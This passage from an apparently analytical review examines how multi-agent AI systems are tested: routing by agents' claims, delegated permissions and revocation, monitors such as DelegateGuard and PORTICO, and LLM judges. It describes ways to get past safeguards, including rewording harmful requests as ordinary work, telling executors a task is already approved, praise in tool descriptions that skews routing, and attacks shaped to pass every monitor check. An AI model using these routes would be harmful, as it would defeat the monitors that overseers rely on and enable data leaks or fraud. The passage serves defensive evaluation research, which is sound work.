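Routing by verified quality, which always picked Sonnet, also averaged 9.3. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that verification helps. If random routing had picked the three models equally often, the ordinary Haiku would have needed to average about 9.7, well above Sonnet. More likely, ten tasks were too few to show which model was better. Sonnet also judged the answers, including its own. The test adds little evidence beyond the simulation, because the experimenter again decided which agent would make the highest claim and had the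 router follow that claim.

#### Do real routers believe the claims?

A suite can test how an agent's description affects routing by changing the description while keeping the agent's abilities the same. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of tools, with and without praise in one tool's description. With four kinds of praise added, the models picked that tool about 43 percentage points more often.

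Praise in a tool's description sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the tool's numeric limit was too small, such as a limit of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised one model's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however strong the praise. Praise can therefore mislead real routers, although they don't always follow the highest claim, unlike Prakash's simulated router.

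The order of the tools affected the choice even more than praise did. When the two descriptions were identical, the first tool's share of choices was 72 percentage points higher than the second's. A suite that always listed the correct tool first would make these routers look much better than they are, so testers should run each case in both orders, as Wang did.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a more realistic case, in which agents made claims about their abilities and bid to review a contract. Only one reviewer had access to the policy documents needed to judge it. The workflow sent the contract to a different reviewer in 149 of 240 runs, or 62%. The rate ranged from 17% to 92% across ten models, and removing time pressure reduced it. The mistake led to an approval in only 6 of the 240 runs.

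## Permissions passed from one agent to another

The agent that a router chooses may pass some of its work to another agent, along with some of its permission. Attenuation is the rule that a delegated permission may only be narrower than its parent, the permission it came from. (Some systems also allow an exact copy.)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists what must not grow when one agent hands work to another: the permitted actions, the resources they apply to, the budget and the time limit. Budgets are easy to compare, but scopes take more care. Software can determine that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records" only if someone has defined how to compare them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces attenuation, the narrowing of permissions as they are passed on, to capability systems, an older approach to computer security in which a program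 acts by presenting a token it can't forge.

OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf, can record a chain of delegations, but Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that this record doesn't by itself narrow the permission at each step.

Permissions can also widen without an attacker. *MasDrift* (2026) is a benchmark with no malicious agents and no planted instructions, so any failure comes from how agents split up and restate a task. For example, "prepare the refund but don't issue it" might reach the third agent as "handle the refund".

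### A chain of three agents

Suppose the shop's support agent may refund order 1042, up to $80, until 5 p.m. It passes this permission to the payments agent but moves the deadline up to 4 p.m. The payments agent needs a bank agent to make the transfer, and might attempt any of these handovers.

| Grant to the bank agent | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund order 1042, up to $80, until 3 p.m. | Yes | It covers the same order and amount, and ends sooner |
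| Refund any order, up to $80, until 3 p.m. | No | The payments agent may refund only order 1042 |
| Two grants for order 1042, each up to $80 | No | Together they allow $160 |
| The valid grant, after the shop cancels the support agent's permission | No | The permission it depends on has ended |

A suite can easily miss the third case, because each of the two grants is fine when compared only with its parent. The software has to keep a running total of the grants. It should also make these comparisons in ordinary code, since a message claiming approval might sway a model.

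The last case involves revocation, which withdraws a permission before it expires. Revoking a permission normally also ends every permission derived from it. Otherwise a worker could resume and issue a refund after the shop had cancelled the task. An offline agent may not receive a revocation immediately, so *AOS* recommends short-lived permissions for risky actions.

Sometimes, though, an agent should keep its access after another agent loses permission. If the shop had separately given the bank agent permission to refund order 1042, cancelling the support agent's permission would leave the bank agent's in place. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps access while at least one independent chain of permission remains.

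*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of cases in which every agent has the same current permissions and the organisation then revokes the same grant. An agent should lose access in one case and keep it in the other. Four open models were given a short extract of the history and got both cases right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When trusted software also gave them the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

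The low scores probably reflect missing information more than poor judgement, since the extract was limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A list of current permissions wouldn't have been enough either. Choi and colleagues prove that for N agents, even a complete map of who can reach whom through delegation can leave N(N − 1)/2 yes-or-no facts undetermined (45 for ten agents), and a later revocation could make any of them decisive.

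### Forbidden and permitted uses in pairs

A monitor is software that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. A monitor that blocks everything, like the health-record gate that rejected all 768 outputs, passes every test case in which the action is forbidden. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each forbidden action together with a permitted one from the same scenario.

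Let D be 1 if the forbidden action goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if the permitted action is completed and 0 if it isn't. The joint score for the pair is:

C = (1 − D) × A

A scenario scores 1 only if the system stops the forbidden action and completes the permitted one. Averaging the two results separately can be misleading. A monitor that blocks everything in half the scenarios and allows everything in the other half would stop 50% of forbidden actions and complete 50% of permitted ones, but its joint score would be zero.

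In one constructed case, three agents each hold part of a 16-field incident record, and a coordinator proposes sending the whole record to a support address. The researchers changed only the policy and what the reviewing software could see.

| | Policy forbids sending | Policy permits sending |
|---|---|---|
| **Software reviews each agent's message separately** | Sent | Sent |
| **Software reviews the messages together** | Blocked | Sent |

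Separate review fails because no single message contains the complete record. It let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions (86%), while joint review let through none. Both methods completed 459 of 480 permitted actions. The permitted cases alone would not have shown a difference between the two methods, and the forbidden cases alone would not have distinguished joint review from blocking everything.

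Other pairs put two values of the same kind in one task, one forbidden and one required. A reviewer that recognised only the kind of value withheld the forbidden one in about 88% of 1,152 runs, but it never also supplied the required one in the same run, so its joint score was zero. When the system could distinguish the two values and code removed the forbidden one, the joint score was 99.6%. The test counted only word-for-word disclosures, so it could have missed paraphrases.

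Pairing also shows whether a safeguard blocks permitted actions. In another test, the policy changed while the agents were working, and half of the 240 cases contained an action that the new policy permitted.

| Method | Wrong actions (of 240) | Permitted actions completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the old policy | 120 | 0 |
| Read the policy again | 1 | 120 |
| Read it again, then check the version at a gate | 0 | 83 |

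The gate stopped one wrong action and withheld 37 permitted ones. On these cases, it is worth having only if a wrong action does more than 37 times as much harm as withholding a permitted one. That could be true of a large bank transfer, but it is unlikely for an $80 refund.

### DelegationBench: three checks and a perfect score

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a service that issues signed permissions to agents in government workflows. Patil built a test suite for it, DelegationBench v4, which has 516 scenarios (150 attacks and 366 harmless scenarios).

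The suite mainly tests three checks. Before a handover, the intent check compares the new subtask with the user's original request, using a keyword list and a small language model. While the agent works, the call check blocks any software call that the agent's permission doesn't list. Afterwards, the output check blocks any type of result that the permission doesn't list. For example, an agent with permission to look up records and return a summary couldn't return a demographic profile.

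| Attack category | Cases | Caught by, according to Patil |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful change of purpose | 20 | Intent and call checks |
| Reworded purpose with an unauthorised call | 20 | Call check |
| Permitted call with a forbidden output | 20 | Output check |
| Call slightly outside the permission | 20 | Call check |
| Use of a different permission's calls | 30 | Call check |
| Expired or reused permission | 20 | Call check |
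| Unauthorised call and forbidden output | 20 | Call and output checks |

The checks together caught all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms in the 366 harmless cases. When each check was used alone, the call check caught 130 attacks and the other two caught 20 each.

These numbers don't quite fit the last row. The call check missed only the 20 attacks that combined a permitted call with a forbidden output, so the output check must have caught those. The output check caught only 20 attacks in total, so it can't have caught any in the last row.

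The intent check added nothing to the combined score, since the other two checks caught all 150 attacks without it. Patil argues that it is still useful because it can stop an attack before the agent receives a permission. It is easy to evade, though, and caught only 13% of attacks in a separate test with more sophisticated rewording.

Patil also reports an 88.3% detection rate for a version of the intent check trained on government examples, and lists it beside the results for the 150 attacks. But no number of detections out of 150 rounds to 88.3%. The figure matches that version's cross-validated score on its own set of 190 examples, so it isn't comparable with the other results.

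Surprisingly, none of the delegation benchmark's attack categories covers handovers that grant too many permissions. Patil tested the narrowing rule separately, partly by having software search 2.7 million states of a formal model, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the design enforces the rule, but weaker evidence that the program does. Other suites focus on chains of delegation. Muruaga tested 99 scenarios with delegation depths from 2 to 8, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* describes a suite with 5,400 generated chains.

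### How much a perfect score proves

A score of 150 out of 150 doesn't show that the true detection rate is 100%. Patil uses the Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from passes and failures. If a tester runs n independent cases and observes a pass rate of p̂, the interval contains every true rate p for which:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. When every case passes, p̂ is 1, so the condition becomes 1 − p ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ z²p/n, which rearranges to:

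p ≥ n/(n + z²)

For the attacks, the lower limit is 150/(150 + 3.84), or 97.5%. With zero false alarms, the same method gives an upper limit of z²/(n + z²) on the false alarm rate, which is 3.84/(366 + 3.84), or about 1.0%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but many of these aren't. Of the harmless cases, 180 are steps in 30 six-step workflows. If the steps of each workflow always passed or failed together, there would be 216 independent cases instead of 366, and the upper limit on the false alarm rate would rise to 1.7%. The effect could be much larger for the attacks. At the extreme, if all attacks in each category passed or failed together, the suite would contain only seven independent attacks, and the lower bound on the detection rate would be 65%.

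Even with independent cases, the bounds apply only to new cases from the same generator. Patil designed both the defence and the suite, and acknowledges building each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. An attack that used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of output and stated an innocent purpose would pass all three checks. If one in ten real attacks were like that, the system would miss about 10% of attacks, despite the bound of 97.5%.

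The service also blocked 45 attacks that used other methods, which is some evidence that it works beyond its own suite. Patil agrees that a suite built by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

### DelegateGuard: five questions about one monitor

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) test attacks that stay within an agent's permission. Their monitor sits between the agents and their tools. Each grant of permission specifies its holder, its purpose, the permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations, and how many more times agents can pass it on.

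For example, an agent summarising a confidential contract can let a second agent format the text and return it to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination for the text, the monitor blocks the handover before the second agent acts.

The main suite has five office workflows, three routes by which a malicious instruction can reach an agent, and three kinds of violation. That makes 45 attacks, each with a matching permitted action.

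#### Does the monitor follow its specification?

It blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 permitted actions. The researchers call the test a conformance check, because every attack breaks a written rule, so any correct implementation would block it.

The monitor also made no errors on 517,401 real emails. The Wilson formula would put its accuracy above 99.999%. But the monitor decides only from labels attached to the emails and never reads the emails themselves, so the test mostly repeats the same two decisions.

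#### Is enforcement needed?

Enforcement is needed because models can follow malicious instructions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates don't show how often a current model would comply.

In longer conversations, where Qwen could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All 45 permitted tasks still finished. The nine leaks with the monitor were all in the code review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read.

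#### What can an agent misuse within its authority?

The researchers wrote 26 more attacks, most of which stay within the agent's granted authority, and compared DelegateGuard with other defences. They also tested five actions taken after a revocation and five that sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

| Defence | Leaks (of 26) | Permitted actions blocked (of 5) | Allowed after revocation (of 5) | Wrong data allowed (of 5) |
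|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules based on data labels | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Scan for secret content | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better at preventing leaks than a fixed list of destinations. Its advantage appears only in the last two columns. The content scan stopped every leak, but it also blocked permitted actions because it couldn't distinguish a leak from a legitimate message containing the same information.

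DelegateGuard's three leaks were again in code review, and Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can prevent them. Such a monitor makes the same decision about a harmless comment and one containing a secret. Since it must allow the harmless comment, it also allows the secret. Narrowing the permission wouldn't help unless it removed the agent's ability to comment, so they recommend adding a content check for public destinations.

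#### How much depends on the initial grant?

A separate component, the adapter, turns the user's task into the first grant in the chain. The researchers kept the monitor fixed and tried eleven versions of the adapter's output.

With the narrowest suitable grant, no attacks succeeded and the monitor blocked no permitted actions. Adding one outside destination to the grant for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through. The monitor correctly enforced a grant that was too broad, much as the hospital software enforced a wrongly compiled rule.

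Three other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send, made the monitor block all 45 permitted actions. In a suite with only attacks, these broken versions would have scored the same as the correct one. The remaining mistakes had no effect, perhaps only because no case exercised them. For example, an extra level of delegation is harmless until an agent uses it.

#### Do the results hold in whole workflows?

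The last experiment had 450 runs of complete workflows with scripted agents. Attacked runs leaked data 73% of the time without a defence and 20% of the time with DelegateGuard, which let every permitted task finish. The content scan prevented all leaks but let only 20% of permitted tasks finish. In a smaller test where four real language models made the proposals, average leak rates with DelegateGuard were between 11% and 20%.

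The result holds, but the 20% leak rate comes entirely from one of the five workflows, which has a public destination and leaked in every attack. A suite with two such workflows out of five would presumably have produced 40%, so the figure isn't an estimate of risk in a real office.

The fixed list of destinations also leaked in 20% of runs and completed every permitted task. The whole-workflow scores therefore do not show that it failed in all ten revocation and wrong-data cases.

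### Lingering Authority: from constructed tasks to real repositories

The revocation cases in DelegateGuard cancel a whole task. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies permissions that should end while the task continues.

Suppose a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with permission to edit one file, then finds that it also needs to change a second. The monitor, PORTICO, grants access to the second file if the task's written contract allows it. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws that access, and the agent must request it again if it needs the file later.

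Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them, to isolate the effect of revocation. The controlled suites contain 68 constructed coding cases, with tempting but forbidden files, tasks that need a temporary permission, and misleading material. The real-repository suite has 14 tasks in fixed versions of public Python projects such as Flask and Requests.

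| Test | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled late-reuse test: tasks completed | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Controlled late-reuse test: late reuse allowed | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Real repositories, main test: tasks completed | 14/14 | 14/14 |
| Real repositories, main test: forbidden actions | 0/14 | 0/14 |
| Real repositories, further runs: tasks completed | 31/42 | 42/42 |

The result in the second row follows from the design, since a system that never withdraws a permission must allow its reuse. The more informative result is that both versions completed every task, so revocation did not reduce task completion in that test. In six further cases, a live model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission. The version without revocation carried out all six harmful actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

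On another controlled suite, however, with 37 cases built around ordinary coding work and five runs of each, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, compared with 97% for a fixed list of permitted tools. When PORTICO couldn't make temporary grants, it completed 21%. It recorded no violations in any of the controlled suites, but in most of those tests the monitor used the same contract to decide what to block as the scorer used to decide what to count. The late-reuse tests used a separate answer key that the monitor never read.

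The benefit did not carry over to the main test on real repositories, where all six setups, including one with unrestricted access, completed every task without a forbidden action. The test therefore shows that PORTICO can run on real projects, but not that it makes them safer. With only 14 tasks, late misuse could be fairly common and still not appear.

The further runs on real repositories used other models and showed a clearer drop in completed tasks. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to permissions that ended too early, contracts with no way to renew them, and models that didn't ask for a new grant. The proposed remedy is to let a trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new stage of work, reopen access. Testing this would require tasks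 on real repositories that need the same file twice, paired with attempts to reuse the old permission without approval.

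## A planner and an executor tested apart

A model may refuse harmful requests less often when they arrive through another agent. In a common pipeline, a planner turns a request into steps and an executor carries them out. To test whether this is less safe, researchers often send harmful requests to a model both directly and through the pipeline, then report the difference in compliance as a single "pipeline effect".

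*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this number combines the effects of three mechanisms. An attacker may reword the request as ordinary work, the planner may refuse or change it, and the pipeline may present the work to the executor as already approved. The paper's controlled suite introduces these changes in stages.

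### Five conditions and three differences

| Condition | Request | What the executor receives | Told the work is approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | The request | No |
| 2 | Reworded | The request | No |
| 3 | Reworded | The planner's output | No |
| 4 | Original | The planner's output | Yes |
| 5 | Reworded | The planner's output | Yes |

If C₁ to C₅ are the compliance rates in the five conditions, then:

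rewording effect = C₂ − C₁

planner effect = C₃ − C₂

approval effect = C₅ − C₃

These add up to C₅ − C₁, which the study defines as the pipeline effect. Condition 4 helps test the three differences, although it isn't part of any of them.

The researchers wrote the reworded requests themselves, so the rewording effect measures how models respond to a disguised request, not how often planners disguise one. The executors had no tools and only wrote text. An answer counted as compliance if it went along with the harmful action or gave detailed instructions for it.

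### How two effects can cancel

In this invented example, a tester has 100 harmful requests. The executor complies with 20 of the originals and 50 of the reworded versions. Adding a planner, which refuses some requests and tones down others, brings compliance back to 20. Telling the executor that the work is approved does not change the result.

The rewording effect is +30 points, the planner effect is −30, and the pipeline effect is zero. An attacker who could reach the executor without going through the planner would succeed with 50 requests, and attackers who do go through the planner might too if the company switched to a cheaper one that passed everything on. Someone who saw only the pipeline effect would wrongly think the pipeline was harmless.

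### What happened with four executors

The main suite has five harmless tasks and 30 synthetic harmful scenarios in six categories, including data theft, fraud and sabotage. Liu and colleagues ran each scenario three times per condition with four executors: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. Claude Haiku planned for the other three models, and GPT-4o-mini planned for Claude. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each answer complied.

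| Compliance rate | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original, direct | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| 2. Reworded, direct | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| 3. Reworded, planner, no approval | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| 4. Original, full pipeline | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| 5. Reworded, full pipeline | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

The next table gives the differences in percentage points, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

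| Effect | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | +21 | +8 | +14 | +14 |
| Planner | −23 | 0 | +4 | −9 |
| Approval | +2 | −17 | +11 | +16 |
| **Pipeline effect** | 0 | −9 | +30 | +21 |

GPT's results resemble those in the invented example. Gemini complied least when sent the original requests directly, but had the largest pipeline effect, so testing the executors alone would have been a poor way to choose one for this planner.

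For a company deciding whether to add a planner, comparing conditions 5 and 2 makes more sense than using the pipeline effect, since an attacker can reword a request whether or not there is a pipeline. These two conditions use the same reworded requests with and without the pipeline. In that comparison, the pipeline lowered compliance by 21 points for GPT and 17 for Claude, but raised it by 16 for Gemini and 7 for DeepSeek.

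Averaging over models can hide opposite effects too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six newer models and found that adding a critic agent changed the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The average fell by 7.3 points in a setup that split each question among several workers. But on a test of whether models resist telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower in the split setup and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

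#### Does the planner protect by refusing?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the planner protected GPT mainly by refusing requests, and that its plans could make GPT more likely to comply. In a subset of runs, GPT complied 6.3% of the time when the planner had refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner had produced steps. The second rate is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests sent directly to GPT.

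This evidence is weak. The percentages fit 1 of 16 cases and 11 of 14, and the 95% Wilson interval for 11 of 14 runs from 52% to 92%, which includes 64.4%. The planner also determined which cases were in each group. If it refused the most blatant requests, the remaining 14 may be requests GPT would have accepted anyway. How blatant a request is may affect both the planner's decision and GPT's, and it was not controlled for. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) call this kind of problem confounding in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*.

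The subset also used the original requests, while the planner effect was measured on the reworded ones. The planner refused 46.7% of the original requests but only 8.9% of the reworded ones. Refusals can therefore explain at most about 9 of the 23 points by which GPT's compliance fell. The rest must have come from something else, such as caveats in the planner's steps, or from chance.

A refusal helps only if the pipeline stops in response. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) labelled which component stopped each harmful run and found that some widely used frameworks could continue after the planner had refused.

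#### Does approval make executors comply?

To test the approval message, Liu and colleagues changed the executor's instructions and reran the reworded requests through the pipeline.

| Executor's instructions | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The planner has approved the task | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Process the instructions | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| Evaluate the task independently | 13.3% | 23.3% |

They take the large drop in the last row as evidence that the approval effect depends on the exact wording. But asking an executor to evaluate a task adds a safeguard and also removes the claim of approval. The neutral wording is a cleaner test. Under that wording, compliance rose for GPT and fell for DeepSeek.

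The drop suggests an easy defence, but this test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a more sceptical executor would also refuse legitimate ones.

### Do the effects really add up?

The three effects always add up to the pipeline effect because C₂ and C₃ cancel in the sum, so the matching total doesn't show that each difference measures a separate mechanism. Each difference does so only if the mechanisms don't interact. Igelström and colleagues define an interaction as a joint effect that differs from the sum of the individual effects.

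Condition 4 allows a partial check, because it shows what rewording does inside the pipeline. Gemini's compliance rates were:

| | Sent directly | Sent through the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| **Original request** | 8.9% | 37.8% |
| **Reworded request** | 23.3% | 38.9% |

Rewording added 14 points when the request went directly to Gemini, but only 1 point in the pipeline. A tester who introduced the rewording first would credit it with about half of the 30-point increase, while one who introduced the pipeline first would credit it with almost none. For Claude and DeepSeek, rewording had nearly the same effect either way. With only 30 scenarios, Gemini's gap could be chance, but it is large enough to make the breakdown doubtful.

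Some of the effects changed with the planner, which is another reason for doubt. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Claude as the planner for GPT, the planner effect barely changed, from −23 to −24 points, but the approval effect rose from +2 to +23. So the difference labelled "approval" seems to depend on what the planner wrote. When Gemini planned for itself, the planner effect rose from +4 to +34 and the pipeline effect from +30 to +66. Claude had a different planner from the other models in the main table, so its results are hard to compare with theirs.

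The quality of the other agent matters in newer systems too. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that commercial coding agents accepted forged information more often after delegating to a weaker model than to an equally strong one, which suggests that delegation alone wasn't the main problem.

Separating the mechanisms properly would take all eight combinations of rewording, planner and approval, but the study has five. One missing combination is a reworded request that goes straight to an executor with the approval message. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that such gaps matter because changing one component at a time won't reveal whether two components help only in combination. The effects may still be additive. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components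 and found that their effects on task performance were mostly additive.

Liu and colleagues reply that the differences they report are observed changes between conditions, not pure causal effects, and acknowledge that the mechanisms may interact. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it fits less well with their explanation of Gemini's result, in which rewording and approval each add to the risk.

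### From 30 scenarios to 114

The main suite's estimates are imprecise. The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 5 to 37 points for GPT's rewording effect and −43 to −4 for its planner effect. None of the 12 separate effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues also caution that GPT's estimated pipeline effect of zero has a wide interval, so it isn't good evidence of exact cancellation.

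Even these intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small test sets and found that with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The t-tests in the planner study partly allow for small samples, so the problem should be milder there.

The researchers addressed the small sample mainly by adding an exploratory set of 84 harmful scenarios adapted from four existing benchmarks: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent-SafetyBench. They ran these through the same five conditions, then combined the results with those from a rerun of the original 30 to estimate the rewording effect.

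| Executor | Rewording, 84 new scenarios | Rewording, all 114 (95% interval) | Pipeline effect, 84 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +11 | +16 (9 to 24) | +2 |
| Claude | −3 | 0 (−5 to 6) | −4 |
| Gemini | +13 | +16 (9 to 23) | +10 |
| DeepSeek | +23 | +24 (16 to 31) | −6 |

The rewording effect held up for three of the four models. The pipeline effect held up less well, and DeepSeek's went from +21 to −6. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* independently found that presenting harmful requests as tool operations reduced refusals in three models, least of all in a Claude model.

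The rerun also shows how noisy the original estimates were. On the same 30 scenarios, GPT's rewording effect was 30 points instead of 21, and Gemini's was 24 instead of 14.

Adding scenarios doesn't show whether the reworded requests still ask for the same harmful thing. If some had become harmless, complying with them would be correct. A language model rated 74 of the 84 new pairs as equivalent, 8 as partly equivalent and 2 as not equivalent, before the researchers revised them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no person has systematically checked the original 30 pairs. Their indirect evidence of equivalence includes Claude's refusal of 17.8% of the original requests and 25.6% of the reworded ones, but their results table gives those figures as compliance rates.

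### Controlled inputs, uncertain labels

In TeamBench, a program checks finished files against expected results. No such program can decide whether a free-form answer complies with a harmful request, so the planner study uses a language model to judge this. The tester knows exactly which condition produced each answer, but can only estimate whether the answer complied.

Two people checked 20 of the judge's labels, and the judge was right on 12 of the 14 clear cases. In another sample of 20, it disagreed with a human label five times, each time by counting an answer as compliance when the person didn't.

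Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash then judged 898 of the answers again. The original judge, which was the same model as the GPT executor, had labelled 47.7% of GPT's answers as compliant, compared with 19.5% for the Claude judge and 25.5% for the Gemini judge. The choice of judge also changed the rewording effect.

| Executor | GPT judge | Claude judge | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +27 | −3 | +23 |
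| Claude | +17 | 0 | −3 |
| Gemini | +17 | +3 | +13 |
| DeepSeek | +14 | +16 | +13 |

Only DeepSeek's row uses all three runs per scenario, so the other rows are noisier. Liu and colleagues respond to the disagreement by emphasising the order of the conditions, which they describe as stable, over the exact rates. But GPT's rewording effect changed sign under the Claude judge, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the direction depends on the judge for GPT and Gemini.

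A judge that makes the same errors in every condition does limited damage. Let θ be the true compliance rate, s the share of compliant answers that the judge labels compliant, and u the share of other answers that it wrongly labels compliant. Then:

measured rate = θs + (1 − θ)u

If s and u are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is (s − u) times the true difference. An imperfect judge therefore makes the effect look smaller but doesn't reverse it as long as s is greater than u.

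The problem is worse if the judge's error rates differ between conditions. Suppose an executor complies with 30% of requests, whether or not they are reworded, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the compliant answers. If the judge also labels 10% of non-compliant answers to original requests as compliant, and 30% of those to reworded requests, the measured compliance rates are 34% and 48%, and the study would report a 14-point rewording effect when there was none.

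Errors like this can reverse a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges scored it about 12 points lower than the other. Safety judges are also unreliable on unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the model and style of attack, and was often close to chance. The sample included only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it was probably harder to judge than a typical one.

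Liu and colleagues recommend much more human labelling. If people labelled a random sample from each of the five conditions without knowing which condition each item came from, their labels would show whether the judge's errors differ between conditions, and could be used to correct for any difference.

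## Errors in planted faults and answer keys

The planner study had to rely on a judge for its labels. When testers plant a fault instead, as with the seven faults in the ordering agent, they know exactly where the change is. They still have to check that the change caused a real fault and that detectors can't find it through some quirk of the editing.

### A fault that one rule can find

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests software that reads the record of an agent's run and looks for the step that went wrong. One part of the suite uses 188 recorded runs in which a coding agent had solved its task, with one fault planted in each.

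In these records, each step that touches a file links to the latest earlier step that touched the same file. The researchers edited one link in each run and used the edited step as the label. In 82 runs, they pointed the link at an older step, as if the agent had relied on an out-of-date version of the file. In the other 106, they deleted the link, as if the agent had acted without the information it needed.

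They set five requirements for a planted fault, and their own data met only two.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The fault matches a documented kind of agent failure | Passed |
| No simple rule can find it from traces of the editing | Failed |
| Edited runs otherwise resemble clean ones | Undetermined |
| The label doesn't depend on any detector | Passed |
| People confirm that the edited step is a real fault | Not met |

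In the clean records, every link points to the most recent earlier step on the same file, because the software builds links that way. Both kinds of edit break this pattern. A rule that flags any step that breaks it found all 188 faults and flagged none of the 188 clean runs, so a detector could get a perfect score without being able to recognise agents' mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues assessed resemblance by comparing features such as the average number of links, which fell from 7.9 to 6.9 in the runs with a deleted link and stayed at 9.2 in the others. They had set no limit on the acceptable difference, so they did not determine whether the resemblance requirement was met.

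A more basic problem is that the researchers edited the records after the runs had ended. The agents never read an old file, and all of these runs had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues call the redirected link a proxy for a real stale read and don't use these results as evidence about which detector is best.

Their second attempt changed a value in one of the agent's tool calls and rebuilt the links from the values, which removed the broken pattern. Six rules designed to find traces of editing then did about as well as chance on 614 pairs of runs. The researchers still didn't count this as a pass, because they had shown for only three of the six rules that the rule would detect a trace if there was one. That seems the right standard, since a rule that can't detect traces would also do about as well as chance.

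An early version of this test wrongly reported that all six checks failed. The researchers also included a detector that knew the definition of the fault and should have been right every time. It scored zero, which exposed a bug in the scoring software that had removed the right answer from the list of candidates.

Another part of *CatchBench* contains a shortcut unrelated to planted faults. Detectors had to flag the tools an agent didn't need, but in 340 configurations from one source, the needed tool always came first. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms.

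### Did the agent see the evidence?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that reach an agent while it works. For example, an agent asks an airline's booking software to change a flight. A fault stops the change, but the software still replies "success", so the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. If the agent had read the reservation again, it would have seen the old flight. A tester might record that the agent ignored this evidence, but that is true only if the agent had seen it.

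A case therefore enters the suite only if the agent could, through permitted steps, find evidence against the false information before first using that information. He and his colleagues built 120 such cases, with four kinds of fault, in simulated retail and airline customer service. They tested five agents in a total of 1,191 runs with faults and determined whether and when the evidence appeared in each.

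The main analysis includes 141 runs with a failed booking change. The agents relied on the false "success" in 101 of them, or 72%. The counts in the first column of the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
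| Never | 57 | 57 |

So only 17 of the 101 failures show an agent relying on the message despite evidence it had already seen. In the other 84, the agent could have checked the reservation in time but didn't. Those still count as failings, but an engineer would try to fix them by making the agent reread the reservation, and would fix the 17 by making it better at handling contradictions.

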